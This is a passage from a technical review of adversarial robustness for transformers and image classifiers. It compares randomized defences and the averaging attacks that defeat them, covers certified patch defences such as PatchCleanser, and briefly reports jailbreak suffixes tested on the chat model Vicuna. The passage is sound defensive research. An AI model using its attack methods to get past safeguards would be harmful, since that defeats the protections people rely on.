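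ProTransformer always gives the same answer to the same query, so an attacker learns nothing by repeating one and can't use a larger query budget to get around the defence by averaging answers. But three rounds raise BERT's running time from 6.1 to 14.3 milliseconds per text.

Hou and colleagues report similar success against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chat model ignore its safety training. They added their robust attention to the chat model Vicuna and tested it with jailbreak suffixes prepared on the ordinary version. Only 1.8% of the attacks succeeded, a rate they describe as comparable to that of SmoothLLM, a defence that has to run the model on many randomly altered copies of each prompt.

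ProTransformer also made image models more robust to PGD, a white-box attack. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, it raised a vision transformer's accuracy under attack from 0.26% to 33.40%, while clean accuracy fell only from 98.74% to 98.40%. That gain is surprisingly large without adversarial training. The weights $w_j$ change abruptly where they reach zero, which may give PGD misleading gradients, so the result needs to be confirmed with an attack that doesn't use gradients, such as Square.

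## Random components against attackers who can average over them

An attacker who has a model's weights can run it on their own computer, where no service counts the queries. This makes it easy to average away the noise, which took up to 20,000 queries for one news item against AdvFooler. Ordinary gradient attacks don't average, so they can make a random defence look stronger than it is. In the clearest test on a transformer, a gain of seven points under an ordinary attack became a loss of almost three when the attack averaged over just five draws.

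### One gradient per draw

If the model draws new random numbers $\theta$ on every pass, a white-box attack such as PGD computes each gradient on the network produced by a single draw. The next pass runs a different network, so the attack's last step may be useless against it.

What the attacker really wants is to raise the average loss over all draws. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so they can estimate it by running the same image $m$ times:

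$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\approx\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x L(f_{\theta_j}(x),y).$$

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used this method, called expectation over transformation, to attack random defences. The attacker knows the weights and the distribution of the random numbers, but not which numbers the model will draw when it receives the finished image.

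Suppose brightening one pixel raises the loss with an average slope of 0.1, and the slope varies between draws with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single draw gives the right direction 58% of the time. The average of 25 draws is right 84% of the time, and the average of 100 draws is right 98% of the time. Each gradient also contains the slopes for all of the image's pixels, whereas a query attacker needs two queries to make one comparison.

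Some averaging happens even if the attacker doesn't try to average. Suppose PGD takes 100 small steps with one random draw each, and each step moves a pixel in the right direction 58% of the time. If the average slope stays the same throughout, the pixel ends up on the correct side of its starting point about 95% of the time.

### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) proposed an early random defence, stochastic activation pruning (SAP), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*. They treated attack and defence as a game in which both sides generally do best by acting at random. SAP randomly removes some activations, the numbers that pass between layers, and scales up the rest to compensate. The smallest activations are the most likely to be removed. SAP works on a trained network without further training, as does the patch and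 coordinate dropping that Gu and colleagues later tried on transformers.

Athalye and colleagues tested SAP the same year, along with eight other defences from one conference that claimed white-box robustness. Seven of the nine relied on making gradients useless to an ordinary attack, through randomness, steps without a proper derivative, or very deep computation. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255, they reported 0% accuracy for SAP and 47% for adversarial training. Accuracy with random image rescaling also fell to 0% on ImageNet, although a similar defence stopped up to 90% of Square attacks in tests by Gu and colleagues.

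The 0% accuracy reported for SAP in 2018 came from a faulty test. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, found that the attackers' re-implementation had made SAP weaker than it should have been. The 2018 attack doesn't work on a correct version, but a different attack cuts its accuracy to 0.1%, so SAP still fails.

### Random tokens: ReiT

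Gong, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Random Entangled Tokens for Adversarially Robust Vision Transformer*, put the noise inside attention and combined it with adversarial training. Their model, ReiT, adds a random token to the image tokens in each attention layer. In ordinary attention, this token would take weight away from the others. ReiT instead uses a "local softmax", which computes the weights for the real tokens as usual and then adds the random token's contribution on top:

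$$h_i=\sum_j w_{ij}v_j+(q_i^\top k_r)\,v_r,$$

where $k_r$ and $v_r$ are the random token's key and value. In "the cat slept", the query for "slept" was $(2,0,1,1)$ and the output was 21.5. A random token with key $(0.1,-0.2,0,0.1)$ and value 2 adds $0.3\times 2$, which makes the output 22.1. Gong and colleagues scale the random tokens by 0.1. Both the key and the value shrink by that factor, so the added term shrinks by a factor of 100.

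During training, ReiT draws one random token at a time. At inference, it draws a token $r_1$, computes a second token $r_2$ whose noise responds to the input as differently as possible from the noise of $r_1$, and picks one of the two at random. An attack step that works against $r_1$ should fail against $r_2$. The noise is linear in the image tokens, so its gradient is the same for every image, and ReiT can compute $r_2$ from the weights and $r_1$ alone.

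This calculation leaves out the gradient of ordinary attention, which is the same for both tokens. If that shared gradient is ten times as long as the random ones, the two total gradients have a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 even when the random parts are exact opposites. A step computed with $r_1$ would then work almost as well with $r_2$.

An attacker can average over the random choices without trying every combination. This weakens another argument from Gong and colleagues, that the $2^{96}$ possible combinations of tokens in a model with 12 blocks of 8 heads should hamper an attacker's search. Similarly, 96 coins have $2^{96}$ possible outcomes, but tossing the whole set 20 times is enough to estimate the average number showing heads to within about one.

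The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and accuracy in percent.

| Model and training | Clean: plain | Clean: ReiT | PGD: plain | PGD: ReiT | Auto Attack: plain | Auto Attack: ReiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, clean images only | 96.57 | 96.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| ViT-S, PGD | 86.59 | 86.55 | 51.51 | 52.86 | 47.65 | 49.70 |
| DeiT-S, PGD | 85.54 | 84.44 | 50.78 | 52.58 | 46.87 | 50.69 |
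| DeiT-T, PGD | 82.03 | 80.73 | 49.33 | 50.07 | 45.54 | 50.39 |
| Swin-S, PGD | 70.73 | 69.21 | 42.03 | 43.89 | 37.64 | 44.00 |
| DeiT-S, TRADES | 84.00 | 83.44 | 53.09 | 53.84 | 49.13 | 55.03 |

Without adversarial training, the random tokens leave accuracy under PGD at zero. Across the 18 adversarially trained models, ReiT raises accuracy by 0.3 to 3.1 points under PGD and by 1.2 to 8.6 points under Auto Attack. It lowers clean accuracy in 11 of them, by at most 1.5 points. On ImageNet, ReiT lowers the clean accuracy of DeiT-T trained with PGD by 0.84 points and raises its accuracy under attack by 0.47 points.

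The larger gains under Auto Attack are suspicious. Auto Attack should do more damage than ten steps of PGD. It does for all 18 plain models, but 11 of the 18 ReiT models are more accurate under Auto Attack than under PGD. Most likely, the noise disrupts Auto Attack's search, or images that fool the model on one random draw are classified correctly on the next.

The DeepFool results are a reason for similar caution. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that flips the label, normally with no size limit, so it should fool almost any model. It leaves the adversarially trained plain models with about 1% accuracy and the ReiT versions with 20% to 28%. Even the ReiT version of ViT-S trained only on clean images keeps 14%, although PGD reduces the same model's accuracy to zero with a limit on the size of the change. Like the label-only attack on AdvFooler, DeepFool stops very close to the boundary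 between classes, so a little noise can undo the attack.

Gong and colleagues don't mention averaging gradients in their paper's main text. They repeated their evaluation up to ten times with new random tokens, but this only measures how much the scores vary. For ViT-S, the average gain under PGD was 1.2 points, with a standard deviation of 1.0 between runs.

Some evidence suggests that the small gain under PGD is real. With 100 steps instead of 10, which allows some averaging, ReiT still leads by 1.4 points on ViT-S and 1.1 on DeiT-T. However, Gong and colleagues don't give the step size, and large steps would allow little averaging. Randomness alone didn't help DeiT-T. With one random token and no computed partner, accuracy under PGD was 49.34%, against 49.33% for the plain model, and clean accuracy was 1.2 points lower. Any real gain therefore seems to come from $r_2$, the part whose calculation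 leaves out ordinary attention.

### The same noise for every token

In *Improving the Behaviour of Vision Transformers with Token-consistent Stochastic Layers*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2021) did test an averaging attack on their own noisy transformer, which multiplies the hidden features in each feed-forward block by random weights. Every token in a block gets the same weights, drawn uniformly between $1-\Delta$ and $1+\Delta$ on each pass. These weights act much like the diagonal matrix in the Random Ablation model, but they are applied outside attention and average 1, so they don't shrink the features.

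Popovic and colleagues fine-tuned trained models for 30 epochs with the noise on. They then measured percentage accuracy on ImageNet with the noise off, with one noisy pass per image, and with the average prediction of 50 passes.

| Model | No noise in training | $\Delta$ | Noise off | 1 pass | 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 79.61 | 0.1 | 79.83 | 79.58 | 79.86 |
| DeiT-S | 79.61 | 0.5 | 79.60 | 77.43 | 79.72 |
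| DeiT-S | 79.61 | 1.0 | 77.96 | 72.93 | 77.75 |
| Swin-T | 81.03 | 0.5 | 81.05 | 79.40 | 81.07 |
| Swin-T | 81.03 | 1.0 | 80.20 | 75.95 | 80.08 |

At $\Delta=0.5$, DeiT-S loses 2.2 points of clean accuracy with a single pass, and averaging 50 passes recovers all of it. At $\Delta=1.0$, it loses 6.7 points with one pass and 1.9 with 50. Most of the loss therefore comes from noise in the individual answers, and the defender can recover it by using more computation to average over passes.

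At $\Delta=1.0$, the standard deviation of the weights is 58% of their average, about the same as in the Random Ablation model, which lost only 0.79 points on ImageNet. Training with the noise from the start may help. When Popovic and colleagues did this on 100 ImageNet classes, the model lost just 1.2 points with a single pass at $\Delta=1.0$.

Accuracy fell less when each token had its own random weights than when all tokens shared them (75.85% against 72.93% on a single pass). Popovic and colleagues found this surprising. It may happen because attention averages over tokens, which partly cancels independent errors but not shared ones.

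For the attack tests, they combined the noise with adversarial training on ImageNet. PGD took ten steps with five restarts, and the averaging version used five draws per step. The table shows DeiT-S accuracy in percent at two attack budgets, with a separate model trained for each budget.

| Noise | Passes per answer | Clean: 2/255 | Clean: 4/255 | PGD: 2/255 | PGD: 4/255 | Averaged PGD: 2/255 | Averaged PGD: 4/255 |
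|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 71.61 | 65.04 | 42.33 | 27.24 | 42.33 | 27.24 |
| $\Delta=0.1$ | 50 | 71.84 | 65.29 | 42.91 | 27.86 | 42.53 | 27.46 |
| $\Delta=0.5$ | 50 | 73.73 | 68.65 | 46.21 | 31.47 | 41.64 | 26.58 |
| $\Delta=1.0$ | 1 | 68.62 | 65.40 | 45.37 | 33.48 | 36.75 | 23.30 |
| $\Delta=1.0$ | 50 | 73.83 | 70.47 | 49.32 | 36.38 | 39.58 | 24.92 |

Under ordinary PGD, stronger noise appears to work better. At the larger budget, the strongest noise appears to add nine points of accuracy, but under the averaging attack it lowers accuracy by 2.3 points, and only the weakest noise matches the plain model. Popovic and colleagues also tested an older defence, Parametric Noise Injection, for comparison. At the smaller budget, its gain of 2.8 points under ordinary PGD became a loss of 1.5 points under the averaging attack. They acknowledge that neither method does significantly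 better than the deterministic model once the attack averages. They add that the averaging attack needs five times the computation, but an increase from 50 to 250 gradient computations per image would do little to deter someone who wants to attack a particular image.

The noise improved accuracy on clean images, by 2.2 points at the smaller budget and 5.4 at the larger one with 50 passes per answer. This may be because it also weakened the attacks used in training, if those attacks used only one random draw of the noise at a time. Training against weaker attacks usually makes a network more accurate on clean images but less robust. ARD also weakens its training attacks, in its case deliberately, but later restores them to full strength.

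Without adversarial training, the model with the strongest noise had 12.4% accuracy under PGD at the smaller budget, compared with 0.4% for the plain model. When the attacker averaged over five draws, accuracy fell to 4.8%. More draws might well remove the rest of the gain, but Popovic and colleagues did not test more than five.

### Learning to ignore the noise

Many random defences fail even without averaging. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, repeated earlier averaging attacks on five random defences with only one draw per step. Every attack still succeeded on at least 96% of images. Against random rescaling, 200 gradient computations did as well as the original 30,000. In three cases Gao and colleagues used smaller steps, so that errors in single gradients cancelled out over time, as in the one-pixel example. (The five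 include SAP, for which they used the 2018 code, so that result may share the flaw.)

Averaging over several draws within each step helps the attacker only when the noise is strong. Against Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of half the brightness range, an attack using 100 steps with ten draws each produced the attacker's chosen label on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw each.

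Strong noise has a different problem, because the model has to be trained to tolerate it. Gao and colleagues call a model invariant if it gives the same answer whatever the random draw. Noise can't protect a perfectly invariant model, because it never changes the model's answer. Training on noisy inputs restores clean accuracy by making the model more invariant, which also removes part of the protection.

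They prove this for a simple case. Inputs are single numbers with standard deviation 1, centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the classifier goes by the sign. The defence adds a random number with mean 1, and the attacker can shift the input by $\epsilon$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the undefended classifier keeps a share $\Phi(1-\epsilon)/\Phi(1)$ of its correct answers under attack. Filling in their formulas with $\epsilon=0.5$ and a standard deviation of 1 for the noise gives these percentages:

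| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1 | 69.1 | 82.2 |
| Noise, classifier unchanged | 71.1 | 60.9 | 85.7 |
| Noise, classifier retrained | 76.0 | 63.8 | 83.9 |
| Noise, retrained, majority vote over many draws | 84.1 | 69.1 | 82.2 |

Retraining moves the decision point to where the noisy inputs now lie, and voting cancels the rest of the noise, so the result is the original classifier with its original weakness. Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of accuracy kept under attack, and the noise raises that share. But in this example the noise never raises accuracy under attack itself, and before retraining it lowers that accuracy by more than eight points.

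Their experiments on Imagenette follow the same pattern. The models were convolutional networks rather than transformers, and each answer was a majority vote over 500 draws. For BaRT, a defence that applies several randomly chosen transformations to each image, fine-tuning on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, but the attack's success rate also rose to nearly 100%. With strong Gaussian noise, attacks aimed at a particular wrong label almost never worked before fine-tuning but worked far more often afterwards.

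Gu and colleagues found the opposite for query attacks, where fine-tuning with the randomness on made the defence stronger. The results are compatible because the attackers in Gu's tests had few iterations and didn't average over the randomness. Fine-tuning may also have reduced the errors that the noise causes by itself, some of which would otherwise count as successful attacks. Gao and colleagues accept that random transformations can hinder an attacker who has few queries or knows little about the transformations.

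They suggest that future defences should avoid relying on variance, or confine it to adversarial inputs.

### Randomising only suspicious tokens

A defence called STRAP-ViT comes close to the second idea. Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *STRAP-ViT*, designed it for adversarial patches, which are small printed patterns that can attract a transformer's attention and take over its answer. The attacker may change the pixels inside the patch as much as they like but none outside it. STRAP-ViT needs no training and works in three steps:

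1. Turn each token's coordinates into a probability distribution with a softmax, and measure how far it is from the average distribution at that position in clean images.
2. Select the tokens that differ most, between two and eight of them, or about 1% to 4% of the image.
3. Change each selected token with a random combination of three operations, in random order: limit its length, shrink and shift it, or pass it through a softmax.

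The defence lowers accuracy on clean images only slightly because it leaves most tokens unchanged. ViT-B/16 drops from 80.5% to 80.1% on ImageNet and from 90.4% to 88.6% on Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs. A patch of 40 by 40 pixels cuts its ImageNet accuracy to 3.6% without the defence and to 78.8% with it. Against all three single-patch attacks, accuracy with the defence stays between 76.1% and 79.2%.

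Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested an attacker who adapts the patch to the defence, a case their main results don't cover. They trained the patch to survive all the transformations while keeping its difference score below the highest score of any token in the clean image. They report that accuracy fell by no more than 15% from the clean baseline. If this means percentage points, accuracy could be as low as about 65%, so the adaptive attack may do several times as much damage as the standard ones. They don't state the patch size, the dataset or the number of random draws per step, and they give no table of results.

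A stronger attack may also be possible. If the defence changes a fixed number of tokens, a patch can score just below the highest clean token and still be selected. A better attacker might fill part of the patch with strange-looking decoys, though nobody has tested this. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels overlaps at least 16 tokens in ViT-B/16, so eight decoys could account for every token the defence changes.

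It is also unclear whether STRAP-ViT needs the randomness. Chattopadhyay and colleagues chose random combinations to make adaptive attacks harder, but they didn't compare them with a fixed transformation or with deleting the selected tokens. Most of the robustness may come from detecting those tokens.

Some of the published numbers are unreliable too. The results for an attack with two, three and four patches are identical in every column to those for a different attack with one patch, and one top-5 accuracy is 100.3%. The paper also says that changing half of the patch is enough, with two tokens as its example, but two 16-by-16-pixel tokens cover at most 32% of the smallest patch in the single-patch tests.

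### What a fair test includes

A fair attack averages gradients over the model's random draws, and the tester increases the number of draws until accuracy stops falling. If the test ends sooner, the published figure is only an upper limit on the model's accuracy under attack. The number and size of the attack's steps also matter, because many small steps can replace averaging. If a defence includes an operation without a useful derivative, such as choosing the most unusual tokens, Athalye and colleagues recommend running it normally and replacing it with a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. The published scores for the Random Ablation model probably come from AutoAttack's standard mode, which doesn't average.

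Athalye and colleagues also list five signs that an attack is failing because the gradients are useless:

- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- Black-box attacks work better than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no size limit doesn't reach 100% success.
- Random search finds errors that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget doesn't help the attacker.

These checks can expose a bad test, but passing them doesn't prove that a defence works. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers have come to treat the checklist as sufficient proof, although it misses some cases. They had published a noise-based defence a year earlier, and they also say that the robustness of such defences often comes mainly from obscured gradients.

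A randomized model should be compared with a deterministic one that has the same training and faces an attack with the same total number of gradient computations. For a method like ReiT, the deterministic model would get the same adversarial training without random tokens. A second control would keep the noise during training and switch it off at inference, which would separate what the network learned from the attacker's difficulty in finding a direction in which to perturb the input.

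Finally, the tester should score each attacked image on fresh random draws, with the same number of passes per answer as on clean images. Averaging 50 passes for clean accuracy but using one under attack would measure two different models. As with query attacks, a single wrong answer shouldn't count as a successful attack.

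## Masking most of the input at random to obtain a guarantee

Randomised masking gives a lower limit on a model's robustness, whereas an attack test gives only an upper limit. The lower limit holds against any attacker who alters at most a certain number of pixels or words. However, the classifier uses only a small part of each input, which lowers clean accuracy on photographs by about 15 points. Newer defences against patches have cut that loss to about a point, but they don't use randomness.

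### Classifying a digit from 45 pixels

Levine and Feizi's randomised masking makes copies of an image with $d$ pixels, each keeping $k$ pixels chosen at random. A base classifier labels each copy, and the most common label becomes the prediction. The base classifier is trained on images masked in the same way, since an ordinary one would classify poorly from so few pixels.

To derive the guarantee, suppose an attacker alters $r$ pixels. If a mask hides all of them, the masked copy is identical to the one from the original image, and so is the base classifier's answer. Only masks that keep at least one altered pixel can change their vote. Of the $\binom{d}{k}$ possible masks, $\binom{d-r}{k}$ avoid every altered pixel, so the share that can change is

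$$\Delta=1-\frac{\binom{d-r}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}}.$$

No class can gain or lose more than this share of the votes. If the correct class has a share $p$ on the original image, it has at least $p-\Delta$ on the altered one, and it still wins if

$$p-\Delta>\frac{1}{2}.$$

If an image has five pixels and each mask keeps two, there are ten possible masks. If one pixel is altered, six of those masks hide it, so $\Delta$ is 0.4 and the correct class needs more than 90% of the votes.

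MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 784 pixels. For $k=45$ and $r=8$, the easiest way to find $\Delta$ is to ask how likely it is that all eight altered pixels fall among the 739 hidden ones:

$$\Delta=1-\frac{739}{784}\cdot\frac{738}{783}\cdots\frac{732}{777}\approx 1-0.62=0.38.$$

The correct class needs about 88% of the votes for a guarantee against eight altered pixels. A ninth pixel would raise this to 91%.

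The argument holds for any network, whatever the attacker knows. Attackers can defeat many random defences by averaging over draws, but here averaging only lets them estimate the vote shares more precisely, and the bound already allows for the worst use of that knowledge. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that a single visible altered pixel always flips the vote.

There are about $4\times10^{73}$ ways to choose 45 pixels out of 784, too many to count every vote, so Levine and Feizi estimate the votes from random samples. They use 1,000 masked copies to find the leading class and another 10,000 to calculate a lower limit on its share of the votes, with 95% confidence. If 90% of the 10,000 copies vote for the class, the lower limit is about 89.5%, which is high enough for a guarantee against changes to eight pixels. A vote of 88% gives a limit of about 87.5%, slightly too low for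 that guarantee.

The masks have to be random for this estimate to be reliable. If the defender always used the same 10,000 masks and the attacker knew them, the attacker could alter pixels that are visible in unusually many of them. Drawing new masks each time prevents this. The protection itself comes from hiding most of the image, not from the randomness.

### How accuracy falls as the mask grows

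The table shows results for several values of $k$. The last column gives the largest number of altered pixels for which the method guarantees a correct classification on at least half of the test images.

| Images | Pixels in total | Pixels kept | Clean accuracy (%) | Altered pixels covered (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 5 | 32.32 | none |
| MNIST | 784 | 20 | 90.29 | 3 |
| MNIST | 784 | 45 | 96.72 | 8 |
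| MNIST | 784 | 100 | 98.75 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 25 | 68.41 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 75 | 78.25 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 150 | 85.22 | 4 |
| ImageNet | 50,176 | 500 | 52.75 | 0 |
| ImageNet | 50,176 | 1,000 | 61.00 | 16 |
| ImageNet | 50,176 | 2,000 | 62.50 | 11 |

Ordinary networks score about 99% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 76% on ImageNet. At the settings with the best guarantee, masking therefore lowers clean accuracy by about 2 points on MNIST and about 15 points on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

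Clean accuracy rises steadily with the number of pixels kept, but the guarantee is strongest at an intermediate number. With very few pixels, the base classifier is wrong too often for any class to get a large majority. With many pixels, too many of the masks leave an altered pixel visible.

The median makes heavy masking look worse than it is on ImageNet. With 500 pixels, the method misclassifies almost half of the images, and these count as failures, which drags the median down to zero. Among the images it classifies correctly, the median guarantee is 63 pixels, compared with 33 when it keeps 1,000 pixels and 16 when it keeps 2,000. Heavier masking gives a stronger guarantee to fewer images. (The ImageNet figures come from only 400 test images.)

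Some of the lost accuracy comes from overfitting. With only 75 pixels of each CIFAR-10 image kept, the base classifier reached 99.3% accuracy on masked training images but 74.1% on masked test images. This surprised Levine and Feizi, because the network was probably never trained on the same masked copy twice. A larger network scored about one percentage point higher on the masked test images, so the loss depends partly on how well the base classifier classifies images with missing pixels.

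It also matters that the classifier can tell which pixels are hidden. For grey images, Levine and Feizi feed the network two numbers per pixel, $(s,1-s)$ for a visible pixel of brightness $s$ and $(0,0)$ for a hidden one. A method published at about the same time replaced hidden pixels with random colours. On MNIST, its guarantee covers changes to four pixels, compared with eight for masking. On ImageNet, it covers a change to one colour channel of one pixel, compared with 16 whole pixels for masking. Levine and Feizi calculate that, for images of ImageNet's size, marking pixels as hidden leaves the classifier more than twice as much information as replacing them with random colours, when both methods need the same vote share to guarantee the prediction against one changed value.

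On MNIST, Levine and Feizi also attacked the model with a black-box method that looks for the smallest number of pixels to change. The attack needed a median of 31 pixels, against 9 for an ordinary network and 22 for the best earlier defence. The guarantee covers only 8, so the model's true robustness lies between 8 and 31 pixels. They used only 275 images because each query took 10,000 runs of the base classifier.

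Random masking gives no guarantee against fog or an attacker who changes every pixel slightly, because every mask then keeps some altered pixels and $\Delta$ is 1.

### Replacing random masks with every possible band

Keeping scattered pixels works poorly against an adversarial patch. A 32-by-32 patch covers 1,024 of the 50,176 pixels in a standard 224-by-224 ImageNet picture, or 2%. For $\Delta$ to stay below one half, a mask could keep at most 33 pixels, which is too few for anyone to recognise a photograph.

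*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) therefore keeps adjacent pixels. In an 8 by 8 pixel image with a 3 by 3 patch, four scattered pixels include part of the patch 46% of the time, while a 2 by 2 block does so only 25% of the time.

Vertical bands worked best. Suppose the defence keeps a band $s$ pixels wide and hides the rest, and the patch is $m$ pixels wide. A band touches the patch if its left edge lies anywhere from $s-1$ pixels to the left of the patch up to the patch's last column. That makes

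$$m+s-1$$

positions. For example, a patch in columns 10 to 12 touches bands of width 2 that start at column 9, 10, 11 or 12. The bands can wrap around the edge of the image, so an image $w$ pixels wide has exactly $w$ of them.

The defence classifies every band and counts the votes. In the worst case, each band that touches the patch switches from the leading class to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two votes. The answer is therefore safe if

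$$n_{\text{first}}>n_{\text{second}}+2(m+s-1).$$

A 32-pixel patch touches 50 of the 224 bands of width 19, so the top class must lead by more than 100 votes. If only two classes get any votes, the top class needs at least 163 of the 224.

This count is exact because there are few enough masks to check them all. The method therefore doesn't need to sample masks at random, and its guarantee is certain rather than highly probable. An attacker gains nothing from knowing every band in advance.

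Against 5-by-5-pixel patches on CIFAR-10, bands gave 57.6% certified accuracy (the share of images classified correctly with a guarantee) and 83.8% clean accuracy. An earlier method, which tracks the range of values each part of the network can take, reached 30.3% certified and 47.8% clean accuracy. On MNIST, the earlier method certified more images (60.4% versus 52.4%) but was less accurate on clean ones. On ImageNet, bands certified only 13.9% of images against a 42-by-42-pixel patch, and clean accuracy was 44.6%.

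### Why transformers lose less

The band method works with any image classifier, and Levine and Feizi used convolutional networks. These combine information from small neighbourhoods layer by layer, so they have to process the blank area along with the band. A vision transformer can leave out the tokens that are completely hidden. The remaining tokens keep their position codes, and attention connects them directly from the first layer. The same property let Gu and colleagues drop random patches to disrupt query attacks, though without a guarantee.

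With tokens of 16 by 16 pixels, a band 19 pixels wide touches two or three of the 14 columns of tokens, so the transformer processes only 28 or 42 tokens instead of 196.

*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain et al., 2021) tested this on ImageNet. The table shows clean accuracy, certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of the image, and the time to classify 1,024 images. ViT-S and ViT-B are transformers, and ResNet-50 and the larger WRN-101-2 are convolutional networks.

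| Model | Band width | Clean (%) | Certified (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no defence | – | 76.1 | – | 0.67 |
| ViT-B, no defence | – | 81.8 | – | 0.95 |
| Clipped BagNet | – | 49.5 | 7.1 | 3.05 |
| Bands, as first published | 19 | 44.4 | 14.0 | 149.5 |
| PatchGuard | – | 55.1 | 26.0 | 3.05 |
| Bands, ResNet-50 | 19 | 51.5 | 18.3 | 149.5 |
| Bands, WRN-101-2 | 19 | 61.4 | 28.1 | 694.5 |
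| Bands, ViT-S | 19 | 63.5 | 31.6 | 14.0 |
| Bands, ViT-B | 19 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 31.5 |
| Bands, ViT-B | 37 | 73.2 | 38.2 | 58.7 |
| Every tenth band, ViT-B | 19 | 68.3 | 36.9 | 3.2 |

Salman and colleagues gave the same masks to ResNet-50 and ViT-S, which are similar in size. ViT-S has 12 points higher clean accuracy and 13 points higher certified accuracy than ResNet-50, and is more than ten times as fast. Clipped BagNet and PatchGuard are earlier defences that limit how much of the image each part of a convolutional network can see. PatchGuard's 26.0% is less useful than it looks because it comes from a version built for this patch size, which gives no guarantee against larger patches.

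Undefended ViT-B scores 81.8% on clean images. The defended version, the largest model Salman and colleagues test, loses 8.6 points of clean accuracy with the wider band and 12.5 with the narrower one. They describe its clean accuracy as comparable to that of an ordinary network, and with the wider band it is only 2.9 points below an undefended ResNet-50.

Salman and colleagues trained the model on bands of width 19 and widened them only at test time, which raised clean accuracy by almost 4 points and left certified accuracy nearly unchanged. A patch touches more of the wider bands, 68 instead of 50, but the votes from those bands are more reliable. On CIFAR-10, they instead found a steep trade-off between clean and certified accuracy.

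Using every tenth band cuts the running time to 3.2 seconds, about three times that of the undefended transformer, and lowers both measures by about a point. The patch then touches about five of 23 bands, roughly the same share as before.

### Hiding the patch instead of the picture

Later voting methods improved only a little on these results. In a comparison in *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the best reach about 71% clean accuracy and 41% certified accuracy for the same patch size. Defences that hide a small part of the image do much better on both.

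PatchCleanser is the best-known example. It masks the image with windows large enough that any patch of the given size lies completely inside at least one of them. The correct label is guaranteed for an image if the classifier gives that label under every pair of windows. When a patched image arrives, the defence looks for a window whose label stays the same whatever second window is added. The window that covers the patch passes this test, because every pair that includes it gives the correct label. A window that does not fully cover the patch may produce a wrong label, but it then fails the test, because the label changes to the correct one when the second window covers the patch.

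The classifier always receives most of the image, so clean accuracy hardly falls. The table compares several methods on ImageNet against patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The last two rows come from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) and the others from Zhou and colleagues. The two sources use different base models, so small gaps between their results mean little.

| Method | Hides | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
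|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed ViT-B | Most of the image | 69.3 | 38.3 |
| ViP | Most of the image | 70.8 | 41.4 |
| VOT-CrossCert | Most of the image | 71.4 | 41.2 |
| PatchCURE | Small windows | 81.4 | 53.4 |
| MRCert | Small windows | 81.3 | 39.5 |
| PatchCleanser | Small windows | 83.9 | 62.1 |
| CertMask | Small windows | 84.5 | 75.5 |

The undefended transformer that Lyu and colleagues used scores 84.8%, so PatchCleanser's clean cost is 0.9 points.

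CertMask has the highest figure, but its guarantee is doubtful. It masks one window of the image at a time and arranges the windows so that exactly six of them cover any possible patch. If the answers disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the defence returns that label. The paper proves how many windows this coverage takes, but not that the rule always picks the correct label, and it is easy to construct a case where it doesn't. Suppose the six copies that hide the patch and one other copy give the correct label, six others give label A, and no other label appears exactly six times. The correct label has seven votes and A has six, so the rule returns A. Perhaps no real patch could produce this pattern, but a guarantee has to rule it out. Until someone closes this gap, PatchCleanser's 62.1% is the safer figure for the state of the art.

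CertMask's single round can also take a lot of computation. By the paper's formula, the settings for this patch size require 1,176 masked copies of each image.

Larger windows lower certified accuracy too. When Lyu and colleagues increased the window's side from 40 to 120 pixels, certified accuracy fell from about 76% to 62%, while clean accuracy stayed fairly stable. The clean answer relies on an almost complete picture when the windows are small, so their size mostly affects the guarantee.

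Some papers report higher percentages for an easier task called certified detection. The defence only has to raise an alarm when a patch has changed the answer. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports 70.1% for its method HiCert with a vision transformer, against 64.9% for three older methods. These figures don't belong in the table above, because a system that raises an alarm still has no label for the image.

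### Certifying an image that may already have a patch

Certified accuracy is normally the share of clean test images for which no patch could change the answer. But someone running the system sees only the image that arrives, which may already contain a patch, and wants to know whether to trust the answer for that image.

PatchCleanser and PatchCURE can't certify an answer when a patch has fooled the classifier. Without the true label, the check has to compare the prediction under every pair of masking windows with the prediction for the whole image. Masking the window that covers the patch restores the correct label, which differs from the whole-image prediction, so the check fails. The defence may still return the right label, but without a certificate.

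A vote over bands doesn't have this problem. If the winning answer leads by enough votes on the incoming image, no change to a patch-sized area could reverse the result. Restoring the original image would be such a change, so the system would have given the clean image the same answer.

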